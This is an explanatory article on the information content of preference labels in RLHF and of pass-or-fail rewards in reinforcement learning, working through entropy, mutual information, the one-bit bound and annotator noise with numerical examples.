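# How much information a preference comparison carries: the one-bit bound and its refinements

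## Preference labels, reward models and how information is measured

A preference comparison is a judgement about which of two things is better. Developers of AI language models collect many of these judgements by asking people to read two responses to the same request and pick the better one. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks by giving each response a score, and use the scores to train the language model towards responses that people prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

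Each pick records which of two options a person prefers. Because it has only two possible values, information theory shows that it can carry at most one bit on average. Statistics measures information differently, and both measures matter for understanding what developers can learn from comparisons.

### From the annotator's screen to a stored 0 or 1

An annotator, often a paid contractor, sees a request (the prompt), such as "Why does bread dough have to rest?", with two responses below it. The first response is four paragraphs long and the second is two sentences long; both are accurate. The annotator clicks on the long one, and the software stores a 1. It would have stored a 0 if the annotator had clicked on the short one. The stored value is the preference label.

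Papers store the result of a comparison in different ways. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) numbers the two items 0 and 1 and records the number of the winner. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, use triplets of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The order of the two responses records the same information as an explicit 0 or 1, since swapping them reverses the label.

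Annotators often give more than a two-way answer, but developers then discard the extra information. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice and records how much better the chosen response is. Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work on the Claude models but still reduced the answers to a binary signal for the reward model. Lambert says in an accompanying lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, that almost everyone does this.

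Ties are the main exception to binary labels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds per comparison on average. Besides choosing a clip, they could call the two equally good or impossible to compare. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and excluded pairs that contractors couldn't compare.

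A single ranking can also produce many labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 labels. The labels from one ranking were far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they switched to processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

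The winning response in a comparison may still be a bad one. Lambert points out that every response shown may be wrong, and the annotator still picks the least bad. A label is also less authoritative than an answer key. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful. The annotators who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high given the difficulty of the task.

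### The reward gap and the Bradley–Terry model

To get from labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one starts by supposing that each response has an underlying score, its reward. The reward gap, written Δ, is the score of the first response minus the score of the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model the first response wins with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

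The formula is much older than language models. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026).

Suppose that the long answer about bread dough has a score of 2.0 and the short one a score of 0.9. The gap is 1.1, e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, and p comes to 1/1.33, or 0.75. The long answer should win about three comparisons in four. With a gap of zero, p is one half; a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99. The gap is also the natural logarithm of the odds: odds of three to one have a logarithm of about 1.1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings yields the chance that one beats the other. (On the Elo scale, a gap of 1.1 is about 190 points.)

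Since p depends only on the gap between two scores, labels can identify only differences between scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.9 predict the same choices as 2.0 and 0.9. One could even add a different constant to the scores for each prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their reward model's scores so that responses written by their annotators averaged zero. The distances between scores are meaningful, because multiplying the scores changes the predictions. Doubling them turns the gap of 1.1 into 2.2 and the predicted 75% into 90%, which can be checked against the data. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a high score alone is no evidence that a response is good in any absolute sense.

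*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, without claiming that human values really are single numbers. The model cannot represent some patterns of preference, such as when people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce those choices. Fang and colleagues describe this restriction by counting free parameters. A set of n responses has n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, and the model has to generate all of them from n−1 score differences. For ten responses, that means 45 probabilities from 9 numbers. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when real preferences do not fit the model, training with unlimited data approaches the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, with most weight on the pairs that occur most often in the data.

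### Training on the labels

A reward model usually begins as a language model. The developer replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a single number. During training, the model scores both responses to a prompt. The difference between the scores is the predicted gap, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a predicted probability. Lambert derives the penalty, or loss, from the principle of maximum likelihood, which is to choose the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For a single comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice.

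If the reward model predicts a gap of 1.1 in favour of the long answer, it gives that answer a 0.75 probability of being picked. The loss is −ln 0.75, about 0.29, if the annotator picks the long answer, and −ln 0.25, about 1.39, if the annotator picks the short one. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, changing the gap in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave the chosen answer. That quantity is 0.25 in the first case, where the gap grows, and 0.75 in the second, where it shrinks. When annotators pick the long answer three times in four, the frequent small increases and the rarer large decreases cancel, and the predicted gap stays at 1.1. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in reward.

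The same loss can also be measured in bits by using base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones, which makes the two losses 0.42 and 2 bits.

### Bits, surprisal and entropy

The bit comes from communication engineering. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) sets aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem and measures the information in selecting one message from a set of possible ones. When all the messages are equally likely, that information is the logarithm of their number. With base 2, the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credits to the statistician J. W. Tukey. A choice between two equally likely messages gives one bit. Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, and log2 24 is about 4.6, so a ranking gives at most about 4.6 bits, when every order is equally likely, although a developer can extract six pairwise labels from it.

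In computing, a bit is also a unit of storage. Shannon observes that a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit. An uncompressed file of a million preference labels takes up a million binary digits. But if every label is a 1 and the reader already knows this, they learn nothing from opening the file. In what follows, a bit is a unit of information, the amount gained by learning how a fair coin landed.

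In the bread dough example, suppose the annotator has a fixed taste for either short or long answers and, for now, always acts on it. A learner (a researcher or a program) wants to find out which taste it is from the labels alone.

The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −log2 p. If the learner considers the two tastes equally likely, a choice of the long answer has probability one half and a surprisal of one bit. If the learner instead has good reason to think that nine annotators in ten like long answers, a choice of the long answer has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits. A choice of the short answer then has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, so a rare outcome can carry well over one bit.

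Entropy, written H, is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a label with probabilities p and 1−p,

H = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p).

When the two outcomes are equally likely, the entropy of the label is 1 bit. When the odds are nine to one, it is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. The rare outcome carries 3.32 bits, but the learner sees it only one time in ten, so it adds only 0.33 bits to the average.

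### Conditional entropy and mutual information

Real annotators do not always follow their tastes. If an annotator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a gap of 1.1 in favour of the answer of the preferred length, they pick that answer 75% of the time, whether they prefer long or short answers. The learner again considers the two tastes equally likely.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. Here it measures how unpredictable the label would be to someone who already knew the annotator's taste. Putting a probability of 0.75 into the entropy formula gives 0.81 bits whichever taste the annotator has, so that is the conditional entropy of the label given the taste. This part of the label's uncertainty comes from the annotator's wavering rather than from taste.

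Mutual information is the average reduction of uncertainty about one quantity from observing another. Write Y for the label and T for the taste. Then

I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

The learner can get the same figure by calculating how much the label reduces its uncertainty about the taste. Before the label, that uncertainty is 1 bit. If the labeler chooses the long answer, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence) raises the probability of a taste for long answers from 0.5 to 0.75. The entropy of a 75–25 split is 0.81 bits, so the label has removed 0.19 bits of uncertainty. The two calculations always agree because the label carries as much information about the taste as the taste does about the label.

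A label's mutual information depends on the variable it is measured against. Suppose an annotator compares two short answers of equal length and is equally likely to choose either. The label has an entropy of one bit, but its mutual information with the annotator's preference for longer or shorter answers is zero, because the odds are even whichever length the annotator prefers.

It is also an average, and a single label can leave the learner less sure than before. The learner who starts out 90% sure that the wavering annotator prefers long answers has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the annotator chooses the short answer, that probability falls to 75% and the entropy rises to 0.81 bits. If the annotator chooses the long answer, which the learner considers 70% likely, the entropy falls to 0.22 bits. Averaged over both outcomes, the label removes 0.07 bits.

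All these quantities measure, in bits, how much an observation reduces uncertainty, such as the learner's doubt about which of two tastes the annotator has. Fisher information, which comes from statistics, measures how precisely a learner can estimate a number from the data, such as the reward gap between the long answer and the short one.

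## The argument that one comparison carries at most one bit

The argument goes from the format of a preference label to a minimum number of comparisons. The target T is whatever a learner wants to find out from the labels, such as an annotator's taste for long answers, a ranking of responses or a complete reward function.

1. A preference label has two possible values.
2. The entropy of an outcome with two possible values is at most one bit.
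3. The mutual information between a label and any target is at most the entropy of the label.
4. Together, n labels carry at most n bits about the target, even if the learner chooses each pair after seeing the earlier answers.
5. To identify one of M equally likely candidates without error, a learner needs at least log2 M bits, and so at least log2 M labels.

A label has two values because of how developers collect data. Every other item on the list is a theorem with a short proof.

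### The proofs

For a label with probabilities p and 1−p, the slope of the entropy as p changes is log2((1−p)/p). The slope is positive while p is below one half and negative above it, so the entropy peaks at one half, where it equals one bit.

The mutual information between the label Y and the target T is H(Y) − H(Y | T). Conditional entropy is an average of surprisals, which are never negative because no probability exceeds one. The mutual information is therefore at most H(Y), which is at most one bit for a label with two possible values. This limit is the same whether the target is a single taste or a reward function with billions of parameters.

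For several labels, the chain rule splits the total into what each label adds:

I(T; Y1, …, Yn) = I(T; Y1) + I(T; Y2 | Y1) + … + I(T; Yn | Y1, …, Yn−1).

Each term is at most one bit, so the sum is at most n bits. If a program picks the next pair using the earlier answers, and perhaps random numbers independent of the target, a learner who has those answers gains no further information about the target from seeing which pair was picked. Good choices can bring each term closer to one bit, but not above it.

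The last step is counting. A series of n labels can come out in 2^n ways, and the learner can name only one candidate for each. If there are M candidates and M is greater than 2^n, the learner will never name some of them. A learner who is allowed to guess will be right with probability at most 2^n/M.

Nothing a developer does with the labels afterwards can raise the total, because a computation on data cannot increase the data's mutual information with a target (the data-processing inequality). *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post about the information in training signals, applies this theorem to a single training update. The update can change billions of parameters, but its direction depends on the target only through the one-bit result. The rest is determined by the model and the text it wrote. Similarly, a reward model can give precise scores to millions of new responses, but those scores contain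 no more information about the annotators than the labels did, apart from what the model had already learned about people from other text.

### Ranking ten responses

Ten responses can be ranked in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. If all of them are equally likely, the learner's uncertainty is log2(10!), or 21.8 bits, so finding the right order takes at least 22 comparisons. With 21, there are only 2,097,152 possible sets of labels, and even the best method would find the right order at most 58% of the time. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so a good method can skip more than half of them. Merge insertion, a sorting method from the 1950s, never needs more than 22 comparisons for ten items, so the limit is attainable here if the annotator makes no mistakes.

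The one-bit bound is not always attainable. Suppose the developer only wants to know which of the ten responses is best. Identifying it takes log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the bound implies at least four comparisons. The actual minimum is nine, because each of the other nine responses has to lose at least once and a comparison produces only one loser. The first comparison carries a full bit about the ranking but only 0.2 bits about which response is best, since eight times in ten the best response isn't in the pair.

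The count also depends heavily on which candidates the learner considers possible. In the bread dough example, there were only two, a taste for long answers and a taste for short ones. If the annotator always acts on their taste, a single label is enough to rank ten answers of different lengths.

*Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) uses a general bound as part of its case against relying on binary labels. It states that learning an exact ranking of A possible responses to each of S prompts takes at least on the order of S × A × log A labels, whereas numerical rewards require only enough data to cover each prompt and response. The bound allows for any ranking of all the texts a language model could produce, which is far more than developers try to learn. A reward model generalises from some responses to others, which amounts to ruling out most rankings before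 any labels are collected.

### A recent proof that uses the one-bit step

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, compare learning the quality of a model's solutions from binary labels with learning it from numerical scores given by a second language model. They generate K solutions for each problem, with K = 8 in their experiments, and assume that a hidden ranking orders them by quality.

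In their proof, they state without deriving it that a comparison reveals at most one bit about the hidden ranking. The claim is true for the reasons given above, but their formula is slightly off because it refers to the information in the pair, not the answer, and a pair drawn at random contains none. They then use Fano's inequality, a version of the counting step that allows for errors, to get a minimum on the order of K log K comparisons per problem. For eight solutions, log2(8!) is 15.3, which means at least 16 comparisons.

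The bound in their theorem is much larger, on the order of K² log K. The extra factor of K comes from assuming that the developer draws pairs at random, with repeats, until every pair has come up, not from the number of bits a comparison carries. Eight solutions form 28 pairs, and seeing them all takes about 110 random draws on average. With error-free answers, the learner needs only the seven pairs of neighbours in the ranking, which take about 73 draws on average to collect. That number also grows as K² log K, so the theorem's growth rate still holds for exact ranking. But the theorem is about learning a nearly optimal reward function, which can require less than a complete ranking.

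Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing pairs the way a sorting algorithm does, rather than at random, would reduce the requirement to K log K. They reply that developers often collect labels in batches and that real answers are noisy. That is a fair defence of the setting, but it means their headline result is an advantage over randomly chosen pairs. For eight solutions, they put the theoretical advantage of scores over binary labels at about 24 times, which is 8 × log2 8. Eight scores would be a twofold saving over 16 well-chosen, error-free comparisons. Each score can also carry more than one bit, so the number of scores and the number of labels are not directly comparable.

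### Ways to get more than one bit

A single surprising label can carry more than one bit, as in the bread dough example, but the average label cannot. If a learner gives the short answer a 1% chance of winning, a win for it carries 6.6 bits, while the average is 0.08 bits. *sft v rl* summarises a 2025 debate about reinforcement learning in which the same distinction came up. Rishabh Agarwal argued that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. He is right in terms of surprisal, since the two confirmations carry 19.9 and 3.3 bits respectively. But an attempt with a one-in-a-million chance of success yields about 0.00002 bits on average.

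More answer buttons raise the ceiling, because the maximum entropy of k possible answers is log2 k bits. Adding an "equally good" button to the usual two raises the maximum from 1 bit to 1.58, and a fourth button for "cannot compare" raises it to 2. The eight-point scale that Anthropic used has a ceiling of 3 bits, which falls to 1 if the developer keeps only the direction of the preference. Reaching these maximums requires all the answers to be equally likely, so a button that annotators rarely press adds very little. Christiano and colleagues note that in their experiments with simulated feedback, ties gave the reward model significant information as long as they were not too common.

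The bound on a series of labels also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs doesn't know the target, because otherwise the choice of pairs can itself carry information about it. For example, in the first phase of training, Mohsin and colleagues pair the highest-scoring of the eight solutions to each problem with each of the other seven. Someone who knows this rule can identify the best solution without seeing any labels, because it is the only one that appears in every pair. If each solution was equally likely to be best, the pairs alone carry 3 bits about which one it is, and the labels add no further information about that.

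Similarly, if only 1% of a model's attempts at a task are good, an expert who supplies a good one gives the learner up to log2 100, or about 6.6 bits. *sft v rl* proves this assuming that every possible attempt is equally likely to be the expert's example. It adds that the advantage disappears if the developer has to find the good attempt by trial and error. That takes about a hundred tries, and each gives a pass-or-fail result that carries at most one bit.

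Developers could also record how long the annotator took. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) models a choice as a build-up of evidence that fluctuates randomly but drifts towards the better option. The person decides when the evidence reaches a threshold. A larger difference in value produces a stronger drift, which makes the choice faster and more predictable. This model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward gap Δ proportional to the drift. For a fixed threshold, the average decision time is proportional to tanh(Δ/2)/(Δ/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent.

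If one pair has a gap of 4.6 and another has a gap of 9.2, the better response wins 99% of the time in the first pair and 99.99% in the second. It would take a few hundred labels to tell these rates apart with any confidence. The decision times differ by a factor of about two, so far fewer timings could be enough. Timing therefore helps most where labels are most predictable. Timing would probably be harder to use with long texts, because annotators spend most of each comparison reading.

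Written reasons have a far higher ceiling. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that a token (a word or part of a word) contains about 3 bits of new information for a language model late in its training. At that rate, a twenty-token reason has an entropy of about 60 bits. Much of this comes from the annotator's choice of words and has no bearing on which response they prefer, so 60 bits is again a ceiling. But an annotator who writes "the second answer is shorter but gets the temperature wrong" gives the developer information that could take many labels to work out.

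### The backflip that took 900 bits

The best-known count of bits in this field comes from OpenAI's announcement *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which reported that an algorithm had needed "900 bits of feedback from a human evaluator" to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The evaluator spent less than an hour watching pairs of short video clips and picking the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip.

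In the research paper behind the announcement, Christiano and colleagues report the same figure as 900 queries, which they answered themselves. So 900 is the number of questions, and calling it 900 bits assumes one bit per question.

That assumption is doubtful because the evaluator had four options: prefer the first clip, prefer the second, call them equally good, or call them impossible to compare. The ceiling was therefore 2 bits per question, or 1,800 bits for 900 questions. The researchers discarded the incomparable pairs, so each stored answer had three possible values and a ceiling of 1.58 bits, or about 1,430 bits for 900 stored answers. The ceiling is 900 bits only if the evaluator picked a winner every time.

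Human error lowers the figure. When training the reward model, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so 5% of all answers would be wrong. If the evaluator always picked a winner, had a clear preference in every pair, and was equally likely to prefer either clip, each label would have an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.29 bits would come from random mistakes. That leaves 0.71 bits per label, or about 640 bits in total.

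The 640 isn't a measurement either, because the evaluators' 10% error rate was assumed rather than observed. To measure the information, the researchers would have needed to know how predictable each answer was beforehand and how much of the unpredictability came from mistakes. Many of the answers may have been easy to predict, which would lower the total further.

The robot also learned from about 70 hours of simulated experience, which taught it how its body moves, so the human labels had to convey only what counts as a backflip. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task by hand, and it worked, though they found the resulting backflip much less elegant. The function is six lines of code with about 200 characters, or roughly 1,600 binary digits as plain text. A few hundred bits is therefore a plausible amount of information for specifying a backflip,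 at least to a system that already has the simulator and its measurements of the robot's position and speed.

### From dataset sizes to ceilings

A dataset of one million binary labels carries at most one million bits, or 125 kilobytes, of information about what annotators prefer. For the backflip, the limit is 113 bytes. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human answers to train agents on Atari games, and the limit for 5,500 binary labels is 688 bytes. For the 5,830 pairs that Mohsin and colleagues built from mathematics problems, the limit is 729 bytes, not counting the information in how they chose the pairs.

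The files that developers download are much larger than one bit per comparison because they include the responses. At 3 bits per token, two responses of 300 tokens each contain about 1,800 bits, while the label carries at most one bit. Those 1,800 bits describe the writing of the model or person that produced the responses. If the pairs were drawn without regard to the annotator's preferences, the text adds nothing to what the learner could already predict about which response the annotator will choose.

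When labels come from a ranking, counting one bit per label overstates the most they can carry together. An InstructGPT ranking of nine responses yields 36 labels, which together carry at most log2(9!), or about 18.5 bits, because some labels follow from others. Once the learner has seen that A beat B and B beat C, it can predict the label for A against C with certainty.

### One bit per episode in reinforcement learning

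In 2025 the same argument became prominent in another part of AI training, where developers train language models on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes a long attempt, called an episode, and a program returns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The same proof applies because the reward has two possible values, even though no person compares anything.

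Ord uses the one-bit bound to compare reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In pre-training, the model can learn up to about 16 bits from each token at the start and about 3 bits later on. In reinforcement learning, it may have to write 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, so it learns less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, pre-training can provide about a million or more times as much information per token. By the same arithmetic, a preference label for two responses of 500 tokens each provides at most 0.001 bits per token.

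Ord presents these figures as upper limits. He points out that a pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, and that much of the information in internet text is of little use to anyone. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the bit count but argues that a few bits can achieve a lot when they are directly relevant to the task.

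*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, applies the argument to LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The researchers reasoned that if each episode provides about one bit, a small set of weights should have enough room for everything the model learns. They trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which they counted as 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA they tried had about 3 million weights, and it worked as well as training the whole model. This result matches the argument's prediction, but it is weak evidence for the figure of 320,000, because the experiment would presumably have come out the same way if the true number had been ten times smaller.

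The true number is probably much smaller. Like the backflip figure, 320,000 is a count of results, and the article says it assumes one bit for each. *sft v rl* derives a tighter limit for problems with a single correct answer. If 32 attempts at a problem produce M different final answers, either one of those answers is correct or none is, so the rewards can come out in at most M + 1 ways. Even if all 32 answers are different, the rewards carry at most log2 33, or about 5 bits per problem, which is about 50,000 bits for 10,000 problems.

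Thinking Machines also equates the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, with 5.3 million bits. That training used 16 attempts per question, for which the limit is log2 17, or about 4.1 bits per question. If every question had a single correct answer, the total would be at most about 1.4 million bits.

The assumption has since appeared in software manuals. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a library for training language models, advises users that small LoRA adapters are enough for reinforcement learning because the algorithms extract roughly one bit per episode. The advice may well be sound, since a model with room for one bit per episode also has room for less. But "roughly one bit" is too high an estimate of what a model learns from an episode whenever the outcome is predictable.

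Developers can also raise the ceiling by changing the reward. *sft v rl* shows that a pass-or-fail check on each of T tokens could provide up to T bits per episode. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number has a ceiling of 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. The same options exist for human feedback. For example, an annotator who marks each of ten sentences as good or bad can provide up to ten bits about a response, but has to make ten judgements.

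## Why most labels carry less than one bit: predictable answers and noisy answers

One bit is the most that a binary label can carry on average. How much it actually carries depends on both parts of the identity behind the bound:

information about the target = H(label) − H(label given the target).

A label carries a full bit only if H(label) is 1 and H(label given the target) is 0. This means that both responses must be equally likely to win given what the learner already knows, and the target must determine the answer. Most labels fail at least one of these conditions. Annotators' answers are often easy to predict, which lowers H(label), and annotators are often inconsistent, which raises H(label given the target).

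Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use this identity to estimate what a program would learn from a person's choice between two short recordings of a robot's movements. They point out that the information is greatest when each candidate reward function makes a confident prediction but these predictions conflict, which leaves the overall prediction uncertain. Suppose the learner has ten equally likely candidates. If five of them give the first recording a 95% chance of being chosen and the other five give it 5%, H(label) is 1 bit and H(label given the target) is 0.29 bits, so the label carries 0.71 bits. If all ten give it 50%, H(label) is still 1 bit, but the label carries no information about which candidate is right.

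### Predictable answers

The entropy of a label depends on how likely the favourite is to win.

| Probability that the favourite wins | Reward gap under Bradley–Terry | Entropy of the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.08 |

A label's entropy changes slowly when the probability of one answer is near one half and quickly when it is near certainty. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the entropy by only 0.03 bits, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers it by 0.39 bits. About twelve labels at 0.99 together have the entropy of one fair coin toss.

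The probability in the left-hand column depends on what the learner knows, so the same label can have a different entropy for different learners. Someone who knows only that a program shuffled the two responses can only give each a probability of 0.5. Someone who knows the annotators' habits may do slightly better. Jha (2026) reports in *Whose Gold?* that the answers in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, favour the second response by 1.78 to 1. That is a probability of 0.64, so for a learner who knows about the skew, each label has an entropy of 0.94 bits before the learner reads either response. A learner who reads the responses can usually predict the label better, and one who also knows the annotator's taste can predict it better still.

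How predictable a label is also depends on the predictor's computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could read but which are useless to one who can't break the code. Similarly, when a mathematician compares two proofs, one of which contains a subtle error, a reward model that can follow the proofs will predict the label almost perfectly, while one that can't will give each proof a 50% chance of being preferred.

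The paper therefore defines information relative to what a given class of predictors can compute. Computation can then create usable information, for example by decrypting a message. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which applies to Shannon's measure and so assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that real models can usually extract less information than Shannon's measure allows because their size is limited. A reward model therefore tends to predict labels less well than an ideal reader of the same text would.

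### Measuring predictability with log loss

Nobody knows the true probability behind each label, but a developer can estimate the average entropy from a reward model's log loss on held-out labels, meaning labels that the developer kept out of training. If the true probability is p and the model predicts q, its expected loss is

−p log2 q − (1−p) log2(1−q).

The expected log loss of predicting q when the true probability is p is smallest when q equals p, where it equals the entropy H(p). With a true probability of 0.75, the entropy is 0.81 bits, but an overconfident model that predicts 0.95 has an expected loss of 1.14 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by guessing 50–50. Held-out loss therefore estimates an upper bound on the label's entropy. If that loss is 0.6 bits, one more label of the same kind can give the model at most 0.6 bits on average about any target.

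The labels have to be held out because a large model can memorise its training labels and reach a loss near zero on them. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) warns of this overfitting in a similar method for text datasets. The method trains one model on the text and labels and another on the labels with the text left blank. The difference between their losses estimates how much the text helps a model predict the label.

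When the learner trains on the labels one at a time and predicts each label before seeing it, the sum of its log losses is also about the length of a code for all the labels in the dataset. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the response pairs and identical copies of the learner. The sender can encode each label in about −log2 q binary digits, where q is the probability the learner gave that label. Both then train their copies on the label, so the copies stay identical and the receiver can recover every label in turn.

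Suppose each comparison is between a long answer and a short one, and a learner predicts that the long answer will win with probability (L + 1)/(n + 2), where L is the number of times long answers have won in the n comparisons so far. If long answers win nine of the first ten comparisons, the learner's log losses add up to 6.8 bits, whatever the order of the results. For a learner who knew from the start that long answers win 90% of the time, the total would be only 4.7 bits. The difference, 2.1 bits, is the most that the first learner can have learned from these ten labels about how often long answers win. The other 4.7 bits come from not knowing which answer would win each comparison.

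Label entropy can vary greatly within one dataset. Suppose a learner can predict the labels of 600 pairs with 95% confidence and those of another 400 with 60% confidence, and that these confidence levels are accurate. The 600 easy pairs carry 600 × 0.286, or 172 bits, and the 400 hard pairs carry 400 × 0.971, or 388 bits. The total is about 560 bits out of a possible 1,000, and more than two thirds of it comes from the hard pairs.

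The learner's overall accuracy, 81% here, gives a less precise answer on its own. A learner that is right a fraction a of the time leaves an average entropy of at most H(a), which is 0.70 bits for 81%, or 700 bits for the dataset. If its confidence levels are accurate, the average entropy is also at least 2(1−a), or 380 bits in total. Entropy is highest when every pair is equally hard, and lowest when the learner is certain about some pairs and can only guess on the rest.

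### Clear preferences and close ones

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, gives a detailed breakdown of reward-model accuracy. Annotators chose the better response and said how much better it was. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and tested each on held-out comparisons. The table gives each model's accuracy on its own test set and H(a), the most entropy that this accuracy leaves in a label.

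| Stated strength | Helpfulness: accuracy | Entropy left, at most (bits) | Safety: accuracy | Entropy left, at most (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 0.71 | 94.3% | 0.32 |
| Better | 67.5% | 0.91 | 76.3% | 0.79 |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.97 | 65.7% | 0.93 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 0.99 | 55.3% | 0.99 |

Strong safety preferences added little to what Meta's trained model could already predict. For the weakest preferences, the model's predictions were barely better than a coin toss, so almost a full bit of entropy remained. That doesn't make these labels the most valuable, because a label's entropy includes the annotator's inconsistency. *Llama 2* notes that human annotators also agreed less often when the responses were similar. Developers couldn't have used the stated strengths to choose pairs in advance, because annotators give them along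 with the answer.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons. They chose the same side in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one response "much better", and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless restricted their main experiment to the 291 "much better" pairs, on which their reward model was 72.8% accurate.

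*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three language models to judge pairs of grammar corrections and had four people check 100 of the pairs. Where the people reached a consensus, the models' label matched it 77.4% of the time when the models were unanimous and 57.9% when they split two to one. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item and were unanimous on about a quarter of them. A language model judge did better the more the people agreed, scoring 0.93 on the unanimous items with a two-way scale.

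Jha's analysis of MultiPref is an exception. He sorted the comparisons into three groups by the difference in overall quality between the two models that wrote the responses. The majority labels of experts and crowdworkers differed about equally often in all three groups, including 48.1% of the time for closely matched models and 51.4% for the most unequal ones. One explanation is that a model's average quality is a poor guide to individual pairs, since a weaker model sometimes writes the better answer.

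Stated strength is also hard to compare across datasets. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that annotators from one contractor mostly called a response "better", while those from another more often gave hedged answers that averaged close to a tie. They suggest that the contractors may have trained their annotators differently, or that one group had easier prompts. "Slightly better" may therefore correspond to different probabilities in different datasets.

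### The ceiling set by annotator errors

An annotator who answers by tossing a coin produces labels with a full bit of entropy each and no information about the target. Most annotators fall somewhere between a coin and a perfect judge. Suppose the target implies a definite answer to every comparison, and the annotator gives the opposite answer with probability ε, the flip rate. For someone who knows the target, the only uncertainty is whether the annotator flipped the answer, so H(label given the target) is H(ε). Since H(label) is at most 1,

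information about the target ≤ 1 − H(ε).

The ceiling is 0.92 bits at a flip rate of 1%, 0.71 at 5%, 0.53 at 10% and 0.19 at 25%. A flip rate of 1% removes 8% of the information because we don't know which answers are wrong. Shannon explained this in 1948 using the example of a telegraph line that transmits 1,000 binary digits per second and gets 1% of them wrong. The line carries 919 bits per second, not 990.

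This derivation assumes the same flip rate for every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors are more common when the reward gap is small, so the calculation changes.

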